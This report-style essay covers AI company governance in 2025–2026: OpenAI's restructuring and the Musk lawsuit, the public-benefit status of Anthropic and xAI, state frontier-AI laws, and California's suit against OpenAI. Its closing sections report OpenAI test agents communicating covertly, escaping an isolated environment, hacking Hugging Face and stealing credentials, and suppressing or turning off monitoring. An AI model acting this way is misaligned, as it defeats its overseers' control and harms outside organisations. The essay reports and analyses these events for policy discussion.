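Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose through his own lawsuit, without the attorneys general. Musk v. Altman accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping. Musk sought far more than the states had, including the removal of Altman and Brockman and the dismantling of the for-profit business. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

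The case could have settled whether a donor may enforce a charity's purpose. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. If that is right, a donor who gives without written conditions has no more say afterwards than anyone else.

The jurors did not reach the question. After three weeks of testimony, they deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. As Fortune (2026) explains, the trust claim had a three-year limit, which put the cut-off in August 2021. Musk argued, according to the Daily Journal, that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI replied that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice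 declined to resolve this dispute before trial and left it to the jury.

The jury's verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal.

So the case did not decide who may enforce a charity's purpose, or whether OpenAI had departed from its own. The attorneys general remain the only people with a clear right to act. Ohio had also lost its strongest remedy against Standard Oil to a time limit, because it learned of the trust too late. Musk lost because the jurors evidently believed he had known enough years earlier. Rules like these make it hard to challenge a charity that commercialises in stages. Someone who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to point to, because the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary and had capped its profits, and the deadline had passed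 by the time the harm was easier to see.

The lawsuit failed, but the trial made more information about OpenAI public. Kolter and Taylor testified under oath, and the public has learned more about the Safety and Security Committee from the lawsuit than from the reporting conditions that the two states negotiated. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, court filings also showed that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

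### Is nonprofit control real?

*OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was "never realistic" to expect directors who serve on both boards to put the mission ahead of profit. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, released in November 2025, gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and omits the word "safely", which appeared in earlier returns. Ebrahim, who first noticed the change, thinks it is a bad sign.

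It may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not change the directors' duties. The wording in these returns has changed often. Willison's year-by-year comparison found that in 2021, for instance, OpenAI's stated aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to building it itself. The binding text is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the agreement with California did not change.

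Ebrahim's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a PBC's board decides for itself how to weigh the interests it must consider and what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. On paper, OpenAI's conditions remove the board's discretion over how to weigh those interests in safety decisions. The board still has largely the same discretion over what to report, because the memorandum requires an annual report without listing what must be in it.

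The attorneys general are more positive. California Attorney General Bonta claims in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensure "safety will be prioritized". That claim is too strong, because the conditions rely on a few part-time directors. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It also noted that state oversight might become more active in practice. Before 2025 the attorneys general could examine OpenAI's business at any time but had no schedule for doing so. Now they have regular meetings and specific promises to check.

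The campaign's more favourable judgement seems right when the new structure is compared with the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, only shareholders could have challenged the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, and no nonprofit committee could have delayed a model. The nonprofit has much less power than it had under the 2019 structure, but its earlier powers had not worked well either. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The business's dependence on people and money limited the nonprofit's control, whatever its legal documents allowed.

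Given Kolter's testimony, "illusory" is too harsh a word for the present arrangement, but the control is weak and the public can't easily check it. Much depends on whether the attorneys general are willing to enforce the conditions, which they have not publicly done so far. When California sued over the Hugging Face incident in November 2026, it named the Foundation as well as the PBC. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which the state could have used against a company that had never been a charity.

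A share listing would put the arrangement under more strain. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI filed papers for a listing in June 2026, now plans to list in 2027, and is valued at $1.25 trillion in a current funding round. Altman said in September that it was the wrong moment to list, partly because of safety concerns. New shareholders would dilute the Foundation's vote and might press for faster releases. They could not remove the powers of the Foundation's special shares without the Foundation's written consent, and California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation gave it. But nine of the eleven people deciding whether to consent would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

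## Anthropic and xAI: public-benefit status kept, and dropped, by choice

State officials could bargain with OpenAI because it had been a charity. Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, were never charities. No official required their founders to choose benefit-corporation status, and they were free to drop it. Anthropic has kept the status through a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion. xAI had dropped it by May 2024, but the public did not find out for another fifteen months.

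### What Delaware requires

Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) wide discretion to balance profit against other interests. Under the Delaware Code, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board delays a model for a month, losing $1 billion in sales, to stop it from helping hackers. A stockholder who sued over the lost sales would probably lose, and so would one who argued that the repair needed six months.

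Owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest when balancing these interests. A director with $20 billion in shares can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable release.

A public-benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and how to measure success, so an AI developer could set an objective of publishing ten safety papers and report success once it had published them. The company does not have to make the statement public or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

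Stockholders who sue to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. The statute also says that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the long-term benefit of humanity", so nearly everyone the company says it serves has no claim against its directors on that basis.

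Public-benefit status has become easier to drop. In 2017, Delaware law still required a company to get approval from two-thirds of its voting stock to drop its public benefit. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, so the general rule for charter amendments now applies, under which the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting stock approves it.

### Nevada's stricter version

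Nevada, where Elon Musk formed xAI, formally requires more. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, directors must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders, though they need not put any of them first. The company must publish a report on its website every year, rather than report every two years. The report must assess the company against a standard developed by an independent body, but nobody has to audit it. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company failed to pursue its purpose.

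To drop its public-benefit status, a Nevada company needs two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. Investors who hold non-voting shares could therefore block a founder who has most of the voting power.

The public has no more right to sue than in Delaware, even if the company fails to post its annual report on its website. The company itself can sue, as can a director, a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares, or an owner of at least 5% of a parent company. The company's articles may authorise others to sue, so a founder could name a consumer group or an attorney general, but does not have to. Even a successful claimant cannot make the company pay damages for failing to create a public benefit.

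### How xAI left

Musk formed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, but the company had dropped that status by 9 May 2024. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, citing state records. For much of the time between the change and the report, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

xAI does not appear to have published a benefit report. Nevada normally allows 120 days after the end of the financial year, so if xAI's year matched the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, shortly before the date by which it had left. If xAI missed that deadline, only insiders and large shareholders could have taken it to court.

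xAI later combined with the social network X, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary corporation, so the directors now responsible for Grok have no public-benefit duty. Its recent listing also concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

xAI broke no rule by leaving, as far as anyone knows. Nevada required a vote of shareholders, and it did not require the company to warn the public or explain itself.

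### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to make its public-benefit commitment harder to abandon. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the company started with the PBC form and added a trust that holds a special class of stock. This Class T stock pays nothing, and its purpose is to let the trust elect directors. Under the plan in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial interest in the company would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority.

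Four of the five seats had occupants in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, once chaired the Federal Reserve.
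- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, advises the US government on national security.

The trustees elect their own successors, as Dartmouth College's trustees did, so the public has no say in who represents its interests. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' careers support that view. They can hire or consult experts, but they would depend on other people to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

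#### Which directors the trust controls

Before the listing, the trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) infers from the charter and company announcements that it had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since May. With six directors in place, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust lacked the working majority the charter gave it.

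The listing documents still say that the trust's directors will form a majority, but the trust now needs consent to fill one of its four seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors by itself, while other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

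The trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they wanted to replace Amodei over a reckless release, their three directors would need a fourth vote, most likely from the seventh director. If that director refused, the trustees could not install another without the committee's agreement. The trust therefore has real influence over the board, but saying that it "controls a majority" overstates that influence.

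#### Who can change the trust

In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The charter in force in October contained no such power and required the trust's consent to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares. loops infers that any mechanism for ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. A few days before the listing papers appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the terms as undisclosed.

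According to thezvi's reading of the listing papers, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees vote through another special class, Class E, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

This protects the trust from outside investors who want faster growth, but much less from the company's leaders and staff, whom it is supposed to check. If the trustees objected to a release that most leaders and staff supported, those leaders and staff could override them. Employees might side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risk, but they also hold stock whose value depends on the company's sales.

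### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, leaving the price and the number of shares blank. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, with trading due to begin on Nasdaq the next day. The company sold about 956 million of them, and existing stockholders sold the rest. The shares opened at $111.50, and the first day's trading valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

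The new investors get little control. A single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. The trust would then have the most influence over board elections.

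The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust needs that committee's consent for the seventh director, so the exemption has helped the founders limit the trust's power.

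The filing gives outsiders more information. In its risk section, which runs to about 94 pages, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company can insure against. Investors and the SEC can sue over materially false statements in such a filing. But the SEC reviews what a company discloses, not whether its models are safe to release, so registration is not a safety licence. Anthropic also states in the first pages that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares.

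The listing also made it far cheaper for stockholders to enforce the balancing duty. While Anthropic was private, claimants needed to own 2% of its shares, worth nearly $30 billion at the offer price. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price. A group of worried citizens could pool enough money to buy that many. They would still have to sue as stockholders, under a standard that favours directors. If they sued on the company's behalf, they would also need to have owned their shares when the board made the decision. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety have the same right to sue.

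Anthropic could drop its benefit status, as xAI did, if its board proposed the change and its stockholders approved it. The founders have enough votes to approve it alone, unless Anthropic's charter sets a stricter requirement than Delaware law. If the trust's three directors opposed the proposal and the three on the founders' side supported it, the seventh director would decide. No state official would have to agree to the change or receive the advance notice that OpenAI owes California.

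### Do benefit corporations behave more safely?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, which grades developers on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Independent experts then graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The table gives the overall grades of five American developers in that edition and the two before it.

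| Developer | Legal form | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control; business a PBC since October 2025 | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation since 2024 | D− | D | D |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | F | D | D |

The two public benefit corporations took the top two places in the last edition, which is weak evidence that legal form and conduct go together. If legal form were unrelated to the grades and the five companies finished in random order, these two would still take the top two places one time in ten.

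Google's record is also evidence against a simple link between legal form and safety grades. Google finished just behind OpenAI and well ahead of Meta and xAI, although Google, Meta and xAI are all ordinary corporations or belong to one. OpenAI's grade improved over a year in which its nonprofit lost much of its legal control, but Google's improved nearly as much without a change in its legal form. Better practice across the industry, or changes in the index's method, could explain both improvements.

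xAI ought to be the best test, because it had the status and gave it up. But the first edition came out seven months after it had left, so no edition graded it as a benefit corporation. It received poor grades afterwards, and it might have received equally poor ones before.

Even a perfect ranking would not show whether a company's structure caused its grade. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then chose an unusual structure, so their concern for safety could explain both the structure and the grade. The index also counts a company's structure and mandate among its governance indicators, so a PBC can gain marks partly for being a PBC. Because much of the evidence comes from published documents, a company that writes good policies may score better than one that takes equal care but publishes less.

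No company, whatever its legal form, scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

### Is a voluntary commitment worth having?

The best argument for benefit status is that it protects directors who put safety first. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can usually justify spending on safety, but they have less freedom when they sell control of the company. The *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, then requires them to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders.

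In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled in *Drakes Landing* that this standard does not apply to PBCs. As the law firm Akerman explains, stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, challenged a deal that would give two lenders control of the company by turning its debt into shares, and Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed their claims. Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC in change of control* (2026) calls it the first written decision on what PBC directors owe stockholders in such a deal.

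If one buyer offered $110 billion for an AI developer and planned to close its safety team, while another offered $100 billion and promised to keep the team, the board of an ordinary corporation would have great difficulty justifying the lower bid. The board of a public benefit corporation could accept it if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

As a public-benefit corporation, Anthropic also warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that lowers its share price. Investors who buy shares after reading this have little ground for complaint when it happens.

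But the same protection covers directors who do little about safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Head Topics, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and not to bend to business or political pressure. thezvi had earlier found the listing papers more guarded. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not make alone the slowdown it wants from the whole industry, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. The PBC duty would allow the board to keep Amodei's promise, or to break it for reasons the directors considered good.

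The xAI case shows a more basic problem, which is that a company can drop the status just when it starts to matter, without asking or telling the public. Companies can already make the commitment firmer under existing law. A Delaware charter can require public statements and outside certification, and a Nevada company can name an outsider who may sue. Those terms would give the public more than the status alone does, but shareholders could later remove them by amending the same documents.

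## State disclosure laws for frontier developers, and California's suit against OpenAI

A company can avoid a public-benefit duty by never taking it on, or by dropping it as xAI did, but neither step exempts it from a state disclosure law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers, whatever their legal form, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, and later sued OpenAI under much older laws.

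### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall on large developers, and the law's fines apply only to them. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to report serious incidents, but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to.

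The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

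A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides that a model could be this dangerous and what it does next. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, protection against theft of unreleased models, and the risks of models the company uses only internally. The developer can change the framework at any time without official approval, but it must publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

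Developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, so officials may know more than anyone else outside the company, although the company writes the summaries.

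Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
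- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

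Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53's own protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works on ChatGPT's shopping features and sees an alarming test result would not be covered. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but they have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

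Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a misleading statement about its framework, or doesn't follow that framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. The law gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

### New York's filing and Illinois's audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

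The final RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, instead of California's 15 days. The act also lacks California's whistleblower protections, as CSIS notes in its comparison of the state laws.

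New York also requires an advance filing, which California does not. Under the rules described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, gives its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, lists its owners. Large developers also pay a share of the department's costs of running the scheme.

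This is registration with a fee, and it requires fairly little information. The department learns who is developing frontier models and who owns them, but the filing contains nothing about a model's dangers that could give officials a reason to object. Hadfield's proposed registry would have collected far more about the models themselves.

The New York filing could become more demanding, because a new office within the department will have the power to make rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general. The act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a company cannot avoid it just by incorporating or training its models elsewhere.

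Illinois approved its law, SB 315, by June 2026. It shares the basic design of the New York and California laws but requires outside evaluation. New York's original bill also required it, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped from the version Hochul signed. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

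Illinois's requirement addresses a weakness in the other two laws, which allow the company that trains a model to be the only one that judges it. How much the requirement helps will depend on what the evaluators measure. An evaluator who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a developer whose framework promised very little.

### Attempts in Washington to override these laws

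The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since before SB 53 passed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding to states with burdensome rules, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work. That summer Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.

In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace state laws.

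An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which stays in force unless Congress passes a law that displaces it or a court finds that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 took effect within weeks of the order, and Hochul signed New York's final version three months later. The order can still make state laws expensive to keep, through lawsuits and lost grants, and may discourage other states from passing their own.

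SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. California may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the developer to decide how demanding it will be. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, as saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Under a law like this, a company can be fined for falling short of ambitious promises but not for making modest ones and keeping them, so any developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer modest promises.

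OpenAI has two frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, is its own strategy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published the second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The table combines comparisons from Not For Private Gain and Forlini.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
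|---|---|---|
| If a model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |
| Outside experts | They help evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangers and safeguards | No such role |
| Risk of losing control of a model | No assessment | One of four risk categories, each with three tiers |

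Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one. That description fits most of the table, but the newer framework also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. The gap on internal models is the most worrying, given what happened in July. It is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

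It is less clear whether California could fine OpenAI for breaking the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit. But OpenAI wrote the newer document to comply with the law, and would presumably argue that only the promises in that one count. OpenAI also has a separate duty not to make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which would apply to statements in either document.

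#### The alleged breaches

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had promised in the Frontier Governance Framework to assign every new model a risk tier in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

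OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for its ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

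This reply is somewhat persuasive for cyber offence, where OpenAI could say it did essentially the same work under another name. It is much less persuasive for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. The Midas Project's case is also unusually easy to check, since it requires only comparing OpenAI's published promise with the reports it released with its models.

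Critics had made a similar accusation about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Not For Private Gain lists their claim that the release broke California's AI safety law among several doubts about whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's September statement of confidence was about its compliance with SB 53 in general.

Astra also exposed a gap in the older framework, which had no safeguards for models with critical capabilities. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. When Astra came close, the company paused some training and testing, and on 18 August it announced new safeguards and a coming update to the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The pause is evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did, but the company was writing the rules for its most dangerous model while already building it.

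California does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case over any of these releases. If it sued over all three and won, and the court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. For so large a company, the fine would matter mainly because it would come with an official finding that OpenAI had broken its word.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and code. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment, without some of the safeguards it puts on its public products. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 and a more capable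 unreleased model as among those involved.

There had been warnings for two months. In Not For Private Gain's account, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then got out again, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems was not running on these tests.

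Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and announced this on 21 July. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious of the three.

#### Why SB 53 did not apply

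The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Its position is understandable, because nobody died or was physically injured and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. The closest fit is the rule about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but the state would also have had to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

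Even a lower threshold would not have produced a prompt report, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until after Hugging Face raised the alarm. A reporting law depends on companies monitoring their own models, which OpenAI did not do closely enough.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its definition of a serious incident includes conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face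 attack without requiring a death.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the broader bill, instead of vetoing it. Its shutdown provision would have helped only after someone at OpenAI had noticed the attack.

The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents the office has reviewed. The report may leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI safety incident of the year, if officials do not change their view of it.

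### California's suit

After the hack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. Bonta served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Both dates may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena. OpenAI said at the time that it would provide information about the incident and its response.

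California Attorney General Bonta was not satisfied with the material he received, and on 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In his complaint, he describes the material as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

One of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also says OpenAI let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

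The other claim is public nuisance, which means conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. This may be harder to prove, because the July attack mainly hurt one company. California argues that the danger comes from OpenAI's continuing unsafe testing, which threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value.

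The complaint names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants and leaves room to add up to 100 others. Suing the Foundation makes sense because, under the 2025 restructuring agreements, its safety committee oversees how the business develops models. If the state wins against both, a court could place duties directly on the Foundation as well as on the company it is supposed to supervise.

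California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court treated each of roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. An order to change its practices would still likely matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

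#### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

OpenAI itself announced in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and it later called the attack a "warning shot". It also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

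Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI itself reported to his office more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during testing. Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 comparable attacks. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell how many until OpenAI describes them.

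California's other claims are allegations that no court has ruled on. The state says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company has a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. It also says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that the company has obstructed the investigation.

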